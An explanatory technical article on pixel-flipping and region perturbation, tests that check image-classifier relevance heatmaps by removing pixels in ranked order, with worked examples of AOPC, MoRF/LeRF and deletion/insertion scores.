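# Pixel-flipping and region perturbation: testing relevance heatmaps by removing pixels

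## What a relevance heatmap claims and why pixels are removed to test it

Pixel-flipping and region perturbation are closely related tests of relevance heatmaps. A relevance heatmap scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to one decision of a model, usually a neural network that classifies images. In both tests, a researcher removes pixels in the order given by the heatmap, runs the model on the altered image after each removal, and records how fast the model's output falls. Pixel-flipping removes single pixels, while region perturbation removes small patches.

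An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one number, called the class score or logit, for each class it has learned. A higher logit means more evidence for the class. Most classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 with the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes.

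A class's probability can rise while its logit stays the same, if the logits of other classes fall. Suppose a photograph of a dog with a ball gets a logit of 5 for "Pomeranian" and 3 for "tennis ball", with every other class negligible. The probability of "Pomeranian" is then about 0.88. If painting over the ball lowers the "tennis ball" logit to 1, the probability of "Pomeranian" rises to 0.98, although its logit is still 5. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they searched for the image that best represents a class.

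The numbers above are invented, but the dog and the ball come from a real experiment. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian and recorded the classifier's output at every position. For most positions the top label stayed "Pomeranian". When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball". A map of how far the probability of "Pomeranian" drops at each position is a relevance heatmap, with its peak on the face. In another photograph, of a car, the strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel.

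### How attribution methods make heatmaps

A procedure that produces relevance heatmaps is called an attribution method. The sliding square is one such method, known as occlusion, which scores each patch by how much the output drops when the square covers it. Shapley values, which come from game theory, extend the idea from single patches to combinations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a feature's Shapley value as a weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature joins each possible subset of the other features. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so practical versions use only a sample of them.

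Simonyan and colleagues compute gradient sensitivity without covering any pixels. They take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, in one backward pass through the network, and keep the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The resulting map shows where a tiny change would move the score most, which is not quite the same as showing what produced the score. The score can also be flat in places, so that the gradient is zero even at pixels that matter. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses this by accumulating gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real image. The pixel scores then add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images.

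Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which also uses gradients, but at the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps a rough spatial layout of the image. It weights each feature map in that layer by its average gradient, adds the maps together and keeps only the positive part. For VGG, a commonly tested network, this gives a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells to stretch over the photograph.

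Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels. Deconvolution, also from Zeiler and Fergus, runs the network's operations in reverse and drops negative signals on the way. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which starts with the output score and divides it, layer by layer, among the neurons below in proportion to what each contributed. LRP aims to keep the total constant, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Negative scores mark evidence against the class.

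These methods produce visibly different maps for the same image and network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares them on photographs. Occlusion produced broad patches, integrated gradients produced a fine grain of positive and negative pixels, and LRP kept fine structure but gave fewer negative scores. For VGG-16, the compressed image files of the maps averaged 698 bytes with occlusion, 1,828 with LRP and 5,795 with integrated gradients. Anyone who wants to know why the network chose "lighthouse" has to decide which map to believe, and the obvious way to decide is to look at them.

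### Why looking does not settle the matter

Viewers can misjudge a heatmap because they compare it with how a person would recognise the object. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with three heatmaps for a handwritten "3". The first is random and uninformative. The second marks the whole digit, like a segmentation mask, which separates an object from its background. It looks tidy but does not explain the decision, because the marked pixels alone do not distinguish a "3" from an "8" or a "9". The third marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left. That empty space is part of the evidence for a "3", because an "8" would have a stroke there.

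Context plays a similar part in photographs. Bach and colleagues note that sky can count as evidence for an aeroplane standing on the ground, and bottles as evidence for a dining table. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also marks the leaf. A score based on how much relevance falls inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would penalise the heatmap for marking the leaf, even if the network used the leaf.

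A heatmap can look wrong to a user and still describe the model correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps were informative about the model even though they made poor sense as an account of what a doctor is. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) states that a map should reflect the model's prediction and not the user's expectation.

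The reverse mistake, trusting a heatmap because it looks right, is probably more dangerous. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several attribution methods with that of an edge detector, which never consults the model, and found the pictures strikingly similar. They then replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, from the top layer down. Maps from guided backpropagation, a relative of gradient sensitivity that discards negative gradients, did not change, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, so viewers could miss that the signs of the scores had been scrambled almost at once.

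An expert cannot supply the right answer for comparison either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Their paper is about language models, but the argument also applies to images. People can judge only an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is. To illustrate the harm a convincing but false explanation can do, the paper describes a judge who is given one alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

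### Faithfulness and the premise of the test

The property that matters here is faithfulness, or how accurately a heatmap reflects what the model used for the decision it explains. Faithfulness is hard to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that researchers have turned it into several measures that are not equivalent. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), the most widely adopted notion is that leaving out or obscuring an important feature makes the model predict worse.

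Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more than others, and removal tests check those claims. If they are right, erasing the parts with the highest scores should change the model's decision, and erasing those with the lowest should leave it the same. Researchers don't need to know the correct explanation or even the correct label, because the test relies on the model's own output. The result is a matter of degree, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that strict faithfulness is close to unattainable and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

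A weakness of this premise, noted in the same paper, is that it treats the contributions of different parts of the input as independent. For example, a toy model might output the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1. Setting only one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Testing the inputs by removing only one would therefore make neither look important.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Removing either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so a removal test cannot show which attribution is better. This may not be a flaw in the test alone, since Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer somewhat subjective. But it does mean that the test checks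 the order of the pixels, not their exact shares of credit.

Within those limits, the test can still distinguish an informative ordering from an uninformative one. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) removed pixels from 200 test images by replacing them with a blurred version, once in the order of Grad-CAM scores and once in random order. The area under the curve of the predicted probability was 0.081 with the Grad-CAM order and 0.211 with the random order. The paper describes this as a collapse roughly 2.6 times faster, though 2.6 is the ratio of the two areas. The result is good evidence that the Grad-CAM order carries information about the classifier, but weaker evidence that the maps are complete or precise, because a random order is easy to beat.

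### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

The test began as a fairly small part of the paper that introduced LRP. Bach and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and nearly all black or white. They gave white the value −1 and black the value 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flips its colour. Removing a pixel here means flipping it, which either erases a bit of ink or adds some.

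Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each and classified 99.2% of the digits correctly. They ran LRP on each digit for its true class, flipped the pixels with the highest positive scores first, and averaged the network's prediction over the 1,011 threes and the 983 fours in the test set. For comparison, they repeated this with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. They also flipped randomly chosen pixels and averaged those results over all ten digits.

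Flipping the high-scoring pixels made the prediction for the true class fall sharply, and eventually another class overtook it. Flipping the near-zero pixels lowered the true-class prediction only slowly. The threes turned into eights, as the heatmaps had suggested, because much of the evidence for a "3" was the gap on its left side. To check the gap directly, the researchers flipped only high-scoring background pixels, and the prediction again fell fast. This is the paper's best support for the claim that blank pixels can be evidence, and it is also why Bach and colleagues refused to grade their heatmaps against a segmentation of the digit.

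They also tested the negative scores. For each "3", they computed a heatmap for the wrong class, "8", and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against "8". Partway through the flipping, the network classified the threes as eights. The procedure worked less well for pushing fours towards "9". It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

The experiment compared different pixel orderings taken from one method's scores, so it is evidence that LRP does better than chance, but it does not rank LRP against other methods. Bach and colleagues call pixel-flipping a "starting point" and concede that digits favour their method somewhat, because a network can learn the task well and probably learns something close to what people see. The training also helped, which matters for later objections. They had added 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which turns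 random pixels black or white, to the training digits, so a digit with a few flipped pixels was close to what the network had been trained on.

Inverting pixels did not work for colour photographs, because a brown or green pixel has no opposite. On the scale from −1 to 1, a mid-grey pixel has the value 0, so multiplying it by −1 leaves it unchanged. Covering things with a fixed colour is also unreliable. Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box may hide a flower but will hardly hide a grey road or the fur of a koala. A single pixel is also a tiny part of a photograph, since the images given to VGG-16 have 50,176 pixels.

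Later in 2015, Samek and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the flip with a general removal step, which can destroy the information at any set of locations in any way. They called the procedure region perturbation. In their experiments, each step overwrote a patch of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, because they reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They repeated each run ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and summarised each run by the average drop in the output.

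The older name, "pixel-flipping", is still used for tests that replace pixels rather than flip them. *MambaLIFT*, an attribution paper from November 2026, reports "pixel-flipping" on 1,000 images using a mean colour as the replacement, then repeats the evaluation with a blurred fill because the results depend on the replacement. When removing pixels means inventing new values for them, the output can fall for more than one reason. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the concern in 2017 that the score may drop simply because the network never saw anything like the altered image in training.

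## Running the test step by step

Region perturbation needs a trained model, a set of test images, an attribution method and a rule for overwriting part of an image. The replacement values are called the fill. Pixel-flipping on digits is the special case where each region is one pixel and the fill is the opposite colour.

### The procedure

For one image, the test runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the unaltered image, choose the class to explain, and record the model's output for that class.
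2. Compute the heatmap for that class.
3. Divide the image into regions and combine the pixel scores in each region into one score.
4. Sort the regions from the highest score to the lowest.
5. Overwrite the first region with the fill, run the model on the altered image, and record the output for the same class.
6. Leave that region overwritten, overwrite the next one on the list, and record the output again. Continue until L regions are gone.
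7. If the fill is random, return to the unaltered image and repeat steps 5 and 6 several times with fresh random values. Average the outputs at each step.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 with the regions in random order.

After doing this for every image, the researcher averages the outputs across images at each removal step and plots the averages against the number of regions removed to get the perturbation curve. The removal order in step 4 is called "most relevant first" (MoRF), and its curve should fall fast if the heatmap is faithful. The opposite order is called "least relevant first" (LeRF). The curve from step 8 is the random baseline.

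In symbols, x_0 is the unaltered image and x_k = g(x_{k−1}, r_k), where r_k is the k-th region on the list and g is the operation that overwrites it. Each step starts from the previous image, so the changes accumulate. This is the main difference from occlusion, which restores the covered pixels when the grey square moves.

The recorded score has to be for the same class throughout. In the digit experiment by Bach and colleagues, threes turned into eights as the flipping went on, so switching to whichever class was ahead would have made the output appear to recover. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines the recorded score as that of the class the model predicts for the original image, and holds that class fixed for all altered images. Samek and colleagues also explained the predicted class in 2015, so their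 test needed no labels. Bach and colleagues had used the true class, but their network was right so often that the two choices would rarely have differed.

Step 2 happens once per image. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues write pixel-flipping as a loop over pixels sorted by the original heatmap. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) instead gives a loop that records the output, finds the feature with the highest relevance, removes it, and repeats. Read literally, this could mean computing a new heatmap after every removal, which would test a series of heatmaps instead of the one a user looks at. It would also be slow for some methods. In the 2020 review's timings on VGG-16, occlusion produced 2.4 heatmaps a second and LRP produced 204, so 100 new heatmaps for one photograph would take about 42 seconds with occlusion and half a second with LRP.

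Step 3 involves choices that can change the removal order. A colour image has three values per pixel, and an attribution method may score each of them. LRP scores can be added across the channels because they are shares of one total. Gradients are not, so in 2015 Samek and colleagues used a norm to combine them, which discards their signs. The researcher then adds or averages the pixel scores within each region. Both give the same order for patches of equal size, but adding favours larger segments when sizes differ.

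The removal order also depends on whether the scores keep their sign. *MambaLIFT* adds up each pixel's scores over the channels and ranks pixels by the absolute value of the sum. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses Quantus, a software library of tests for explanations, and switches off its option to take absolute values. Suppose three regions contribute exactly 5, −4 and 1 to a logit of 2. Ranking by signed score removes them in the order 5, 1, −4, and the logit goes from 2 to −3, −4 and finally 0. Ranking by absolute value removes the −4 region second, which raises the logit again, so it goes from 2 to −3, 1 and finally 0. The heatmap is perfect in both cases, but the second curve looks worse. Signed scores are the better match for a falling MoRF curve, which measures evidence in favour of a class, while absolute values make sense for finding regions that matter in either direction.

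Some heatmaps also contain many equal scores. Grad-CAM, for example, keeps only positive values, so large areas can end up at exactly zero. Shanklin and colleagues specify that a fixed rule should break such ties. The rule itself can affect the result. If it removes tied regions in reading order, those at the top of the photograph disappear first.

The random order in step 8 is necessary because almost any damage to an image tends to lower the output. A fall from 0.90 to 0.10 is no evidence for a heatmap if random removal produces the same fall. Most heatmaps beat the random baseline, but not all do so from the start. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, removed single pixels from ImageNet photographs and found that VGG-16's score at first fell faster when they removed pixels in random order than when they followed Grad-CAM's order.

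The last step is to average over images. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes the usual result as a single curve, averaged over the test images, as a function of the number of pixels removed. This curve doesn't show how much the images differ. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast MRI, keeps this information by scoring each image first, then reports the mean score with a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side). If the score is an average of outputs, this mean equals the score of the averaged curve.

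### Which output to record

The output in steps 1 and 5 can be a logit, a probability, the model's accuracy or the share of images whose prediction changes. Researchers currently use all four, and the same removals can produce different results depending on the choice.

*Hidden Monotonicity* records the logit of the explained class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* records the model's confidence, in steps of 5% of the perturbation. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tracks top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the correct one, as the percentage of altered pixels grows. Measuring accuracy makes the test depend on labels again. Each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so an accuracy curve needs many images before it is smooth enough to read.

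Wang and Wang object to accuracy for a more basic reason. A heatmap explains the score of one class, but accuracy also depends on the scores of the other classes, which the heatmap does not explain. They show that accuracy can therefore mislead even for a linear model, where the correct attribution is known.

If the test records accuracy, a wrong pixel order can score better than the correct one at the first step. For example, an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and removing a pixel sets it to 0. The logit of class A is 3 times the first pixel plus 2 times the second, so it starts at 5. The logit of class B is 3.5 times the first pixel, so it starts at 3.5, and the model predicts A. The first pixel contributes most to A, so a correct heatmap for A ranks it first. Removing it lowers A's logit from 5 to 2, but it also lowers B's logit to 0, so the prediction stays at A. Removing the second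 pixel instead lowers A's logit only to 3, but B's logit stays at 3.5, so the prediction flips to B.

Probabilities have the same problem, because softmax makes each one depend on the logits of the other classes too. In the same example, the probability of A starts at 0.82. Removing the more important pixel raises it to 0.88, and removing the less important one lowers it to 0.38. If a heatmap explains a logit, that logit is the most suitable score to measure. But a user who wants to know why the model preferred A to B may care more about the probability. In that case, it would be fairer to test an attribution method that explains the difference between the two classes.

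The share of changed predictions has another weakness in that it depends on a threshold. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on AI for conservation monitoring, defines the flip rate as the share of cases in which a perturbation pushes the model's confidence in its target below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a flip, but the larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. The paper therefore also reports the average drop in confidence, both for all cases and for only those that did not flip.

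### From a curve to a score

To compare many heatmaps, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. The score that Samek and colleagues proposed in 2015 is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = ⟨ 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x_0) − f(x_k)] ⟩

Here f is the recorded output, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Each term in the sum is the total drop since the start, so the AOPC is the average drop over the steps. A higher value means the output fell sooner or further.

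For a single image, the starting output f(x_0) is the same in every term. Adding it up L+1 times and dividing by L+1 gives it back unchanged, which leaves

AOPC = f(x_0) − 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} f(x_k).

The AOPC of one image is its starting score minus the mean height of its curve.

The following example uses invented numbers and an image with four regions. The researcher removes all four, once in MoRF order and once in random order.

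| Regions removed | Output, MoRF | Drop, MoRF | Output, random | Drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

In MoRF order, the drops add up to 2.50, and dividing by 5 gives an AOPC of 0.50. Subtracting the curve's mean height, 2.00 / 5 = 0.40, from the starting score of 0.90 also gives 0.50. In random order the AOPC is 1.75 / 5 = 0.35, so the heatmap's gain over random is 0.15.

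Both curves end at 0.10, because with a fixed fill the image looks the same once all its regions are gone. They differ only in when the output falls. If d_j is the fall in output caused by the j-th removal, the sum in the AOPC is L·d_1 + (L−1)·d_2 + … + 1·d_L. The first fall counts L times because it lowers every later point on the curve, and the last counts once. In the example, the MoRF falls are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and 4 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10 + 0.10 is again 2.50.

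Some papers leave out the term for k = 0, which is always zero, and divide by L. The MoRF score in the example then rises to 2.50 / 4 = 0.625, the random score to about 0.44 and the gain to about 0.19. Every score grows by the same factor, (L+1)/L, so heatmaps tested with the same number of steps keep the same ranking. The difference is 25% with four steps and 1% with 100, and it matters only when comparing scores from different papers.

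Other papers report the area under the curve, for which lower is better. This is again the mean height, but papers compute it in different ways. The loop in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* records the output before each removal, so it omits the image with every region gone, while the loop in the 2020 review records the output after each removal, so it omits the unaltered image. If each area is the mean of the recorded points, the MoRF curve above scores 0.475 with the first loop and 0.275 with the second. A program that joins all five points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them would return 0.375. All three calculations are valid, but readers can't compare a paper's result with others unless the paper says how it computed the area.

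The stopping point has a larger effect than any of this. In the example, the gain over random is 0.15 after one removal, 0.20 after two, 0.19 after three and 0.15 after four. It shrinks at the end because both orders approach the same blank image. Samek and colleagues were mainly interested in the most relevant regions, and in 2015 they plotted the AOPC as a function of L to show every stopping point. Newer papers often pick one or two. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports the area at 5% and at 20% of the pixels, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports the first 30% of the steps next to the full curve.

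A single score also does not show the shape of the curve. Outputs of 0.90, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10 give the same AOPC as the MoRF order above, 0.50, but this curve drops faster at first and then nearly levels off. The 2020 review found a similar pattern in real data. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another common image classifier, integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall, but its curve flattened out later. Replacing 10% of the pixels in a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog removed most of its score, although the photograph still looked almost intact to a person. Occlusion and LRP lowered the output more steadily. Plotting the curves shows such differences even when the AOPC does not. Which behaviour is better depends on what the heatmap is for.

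### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues used the procedure to compare LRP, deconvolution and gradient sensitivity on photographs. They took 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets, SUN397 and MIT Places, contain scenes such as abbeys and volcanoes. The third, ILSVRC2012, comes from the ImageNet competition and has more pictures of single objects.

Samek and colleagues classified the images with two publicly available convolutional networks that shared an architecture, and they left both unchanged. One was trained on about 2.4 million MIT Places images to recognize 205 scene categories, and they used it for both scene datasets. The other was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

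Samek and colleagues divided each image into non-overlapping patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Each patch covered 0.157% of the image, and they removed the first 100, or 15.7% of the image. The 2017 version of their paper explains that they chose this patch size because it let them alter a substantial part of the image in 100 steps, the most they could compute, and because it roughly matched the size of the filters in the networks. They replaced the removed pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. With ten repeats of each run, the test needed about five million altered images for each heatmap method on each dataset. They stopped at 5,040 images because two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

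LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random baseline. Gradient sensitivity came last, and on SUN397 its AOPC curve lay below that of the random order, so picking patches at random would have been a better way to find the important parts of those images.

On the MIT Places images, gradient sensitivity did beat random removal, at least in the first steps. The network was the same for both datasets, so the difference must come from the images. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 pictures are less like the network's training data, and that gradients, which describe only how the output responds to very small changes in an image, are unreliable for them. This is plausible, but the experiment did not rule out other differences between the datasets as the cause.

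The published version gives a more intuitive reason why gradients do poorly in general. In a photograph of a scooter, the gradient map highlights the empty street. This is correct for a gradient, because painting something like a motorbike onto the street would raise the score for "scooter". But the network's "scooter" classification didn't come from the street, so covering it with noise should lower the score only a little.

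The gap between the heatmap methods and the random order was also much larger on the object photographs of ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene datasets. Samek and colleagues attribute this to clutter in scenes, which contain evidence almost everywhere, so that a random patch is likely to hit some of it. The background of an object photograph matters less. The size of the gain over random order therefore depends on the images as well as the heatmaps.

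#### Variants of the experiment

LRP has several versions, and the choice between them mattered. LRP divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions, which means dividing by the sum of those contributions. When this sum is close to zero, the shares can be much larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. For example, contributions of 10 and −9 add up to 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 10 and −9. One version of LRP adds a constant, ε, to the magnitude of the sum, which shrinks the shares to 5 and −4.5 with ε = 1, and to about 0.10 and −0.09 with ε = 100. Another version handles positive and negative contributions separately.

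The version of LRP with ε did slightly better than the one that separates positive and negative contributions, and ε = 100 did much better than ε = 0.01. In a later run, ε = 1 beat both larger and smaller values. Samek and colleagues conclude that some stabilisation helps but that too much suppresses small contributions. Whether LRP comes first therefore depends on which version is tested.

That later run, in an appendix to the 2017 version, repeated the comparison with regions of 1 by 1, 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 19 by 19 pixels. The version of LRP with ε came first at every size, but second place depended on the size, with deconvolution beating gradient sensitivity only at 9 by 9 and 19 by 19. Samek and colleagues link this to the networks' filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution maps contain many patterns that look like whole filters, so removing a patch of about that size disables a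 filter's response, while removing a single pixel hardly disturbs it. The results support LRP's lead within this set-up, but they also show that the choice of region size can decide which of two methods looks better. The team left out the random baseline to save computing time, so the appendix has no evidence on whether the methods still beat chance at the other sizes.

They also repeated the main comparison with dropout switched on, and the ranking stayed the same. Dropout disables randomly chosen neurons during training and is normally off when a network is in use.

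#### Does the test favour LRP?

All five people who wrote the 2015 comparison had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP, so readers might suspect that they designed the test to favor their own method. They reply that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification. This assumption does not depend on conservation, the principle that makes LRP's scores add up to the output.

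That reply is correct about conservation. The test cannot measure whether a heatmap's scores add up to the correct total. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes their total but not their order, so the AOPC stays the same.

Samek and colleagues argue that their set-up slightly disadvantaged LRP. They had designed LRP for yes-or-no classifiers, where an output of 0 means complete uncertainty. The networks in the comparison had learned only to give the correct class the highest score, so their point of greatest uncertainty probably lay above 0. The team chose not to retrain the networks to suit LRP, and kept its settings from the earlier paper instead of tuning them.

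The test is still not neutral between LRP and gradient sensitivity, because the two methods measure different things. Wang and Wang illustrate this with a linear model, whose output is a sum of weights times pixel values. Suppose two pixels have values 10 and 1 and weights 1 and 3. They contribute 10 and 3 to the output of 13, so a heatmap of contributions ranks the first pixel higher, and removing it lowers the output to 3. The gradient at each pixel is its weight, so a gradient heatmap ranks the second pixel higher, and removing that pixel lowers the output only to 10. The gradient heatmap correctly shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but it does worse on the test because removing pixels measures their contributions.

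Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis targets a slightly different problem. LRP's better result is therefore good evidence for using LRP to find the pixels behind a decision, but it is poor evidence that gradients are faulty. LRP's better result against deconvolution is more informative because deconvolution, like LRP, aims to show which patterns in an image led to the prediction.

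#### File sizes and the link to network performance

The team added a second criterion that does not involve removing anything. They reasoned that a good heatmap marks only the relevant regions, so it should contain little noise and compress well. The table gives the average heatmap file size in kilobytes, as Samek and colleagues reported it in 2015.

| Dataset | Format | Gradient sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
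|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

The order matched the AOPC ranking on every dataset, and LRP's PNG file was the smallest for almost every image. LRP also did better on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are.

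This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because a blank heatmap would compress best and explain nothing. When the 2020 review added occlusion, occlusion's coarse heatmaps produced the smallest files, much smaller than LRP's. By then Samek and colleagues were treating file size as a sign of how easily a person can read a heatmap, separately from faithfulness, and that use seems easier to defend.

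In the last experiment of the 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues tested whether the AOPC of a network's heatmaps is related to the network's performance. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, and found that the two were correlated when measured at different points in training. Their explanation is that a well-trained network relies on meaningful structures in the image, which a heatmap can single out, while a poorly trained one relies on general statistics of the whole image. If the correlation held more widely, researchers could estimate a network's performance without labelled test images, since the AOPC needs only the network's own predictions.

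The team presented this as a brief first look on one modest dataset, and suggested that the AOPC could indicate performance at least among networks with the same architecture. Rising confidence during training is a simpler explanation that needs to be ruled out. When the output cannot go below zero, the AOPC of an image can never exceed its starting score. A more confident network starts with higher scores, which can drop further, so its AOPC could rise even if its heatmaps were no better at ranking regions.

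## Choosing the order and the size of what is removed

In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues removed only the highest-scored 15.7% of each image, so the order of the other 84% did not affect the score. To test that part of the ranking, a researcher has to remove the lowest-scored regions first. The result then also depends on how large the regions are and how many are removed between two runs of the model.

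### Most relevant first and least relevant first

MoRF removal tests whether the model's output depends on the highest-ranked regions. The output falls early if it does. LeRF removal tests whether the model works without the lowest-ranked regions, in which case the output stays high until little more than the top of the ranking is left.

Suppose the researcher removes the four regions from the earlier example in LeRF order and gets outputs of 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10. The drops are 0, 0.02, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80, which add up to 1.22. Dividing by 5 gives an AOPC of 0.244. Lower is now better, so the heatmap's score is 0.106 better than the random order's 0.35. In MoRF order, it scored 0.50, which was 0.15 better than random.

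Subtracting one AOPC from the other gives 0.50 − 0.244 = 0.256, the area between the two curves. A related measure is called symmetric relevance gain. The difference is zero on average for a random ranking, because reversing a random order gives another random order, so no separate random baseline is needed. But two heatmaps can both score 0.256 for different reasons, one because the top of its ranking is good and the other because the bottom is.

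If every region contributed a fixed amount to the output, LeRF removal would add no information. The fall from the region in place j would count L+1−j times in the MoRF sum and j times in the LeRF sum, or L+1 times in total. The two AOPCs would therefore always add up to the total fall. In the example they add up to 0.744, but the total fall is 0.80, so the regions must interact. Removing the top region lowers the output by 0.40 while the others are present and by 0.50 when it is the last one left.

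Which of the two removal orders can expose a bad ranking depends on how the regions interact. In the toy models below, regions A and B carry evidence and region C is blank. Each region has the value 1 when intact and 0 when removed. The ranking A, B, C is sensible, while A, C, B wrongly puts the blank region above B.

| Model's output | Ranking | Outputs, MoRF | Outputs, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B | A, B, C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
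| Larger of A and B | A, C, B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Smaller of A and B | A, B, C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Smaller of A and B | A, C, B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first model, either A or B is enough to produce the output, so only the MoRF curve gets worse when the heatmap misplaces B. In the second model, the output requires both, so the same mistake worsens only the LeRF curve. Because real images contain both kinds of evidence, the two orders can rank attribution methods differently, and it is a good idea to run both.

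### Deletion and insertion

Many papers call their tests deletion and insertion, after Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's *RISE* (2018). *Learn to Rank* gives the definitions as

deletion = 1/N · Σ_{k=1}^{N} f(x without its top k pixels)

insertion = 1/N · Σ_{k=1}^{N} f(blank image with the top k pixels of x)

where N is the number of pixels and f is the probability of the explained class. The blank image supplies the fill, and may be black, grey or a blurred copy of x. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

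Deletion is the same as MoRF removal, and insertion is LeRF removal in reverse. Adding the most relevant 30% of pixels to a blank image produces the same image as removing the least relevant 70% from the original. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, omits LeRF removal for this reason. In the four-region example, insertion gives 0.10, 0.60, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, which are the LeRF outputs in reverse, and the mean height of the curve is 0.656 either way.

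This holds only if both tests use the same ranking and the same fill. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph and ends deletion at that same copy, so its insertion score is also a LeRF score. If deletion instead replaced pixels with grey, the two tests would produce different images even with matching masks.

A common summary score is insertion minus deletion, which equals the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves if both scores use all the recorded outputs. In the formulas above, deletion omits the unaltered image and insertion omits the blank one, so with four regions the score is 0.795 − 0.275 = 0.52 instead of 0.256. With hundreds of steps, these omissions hardly matter.

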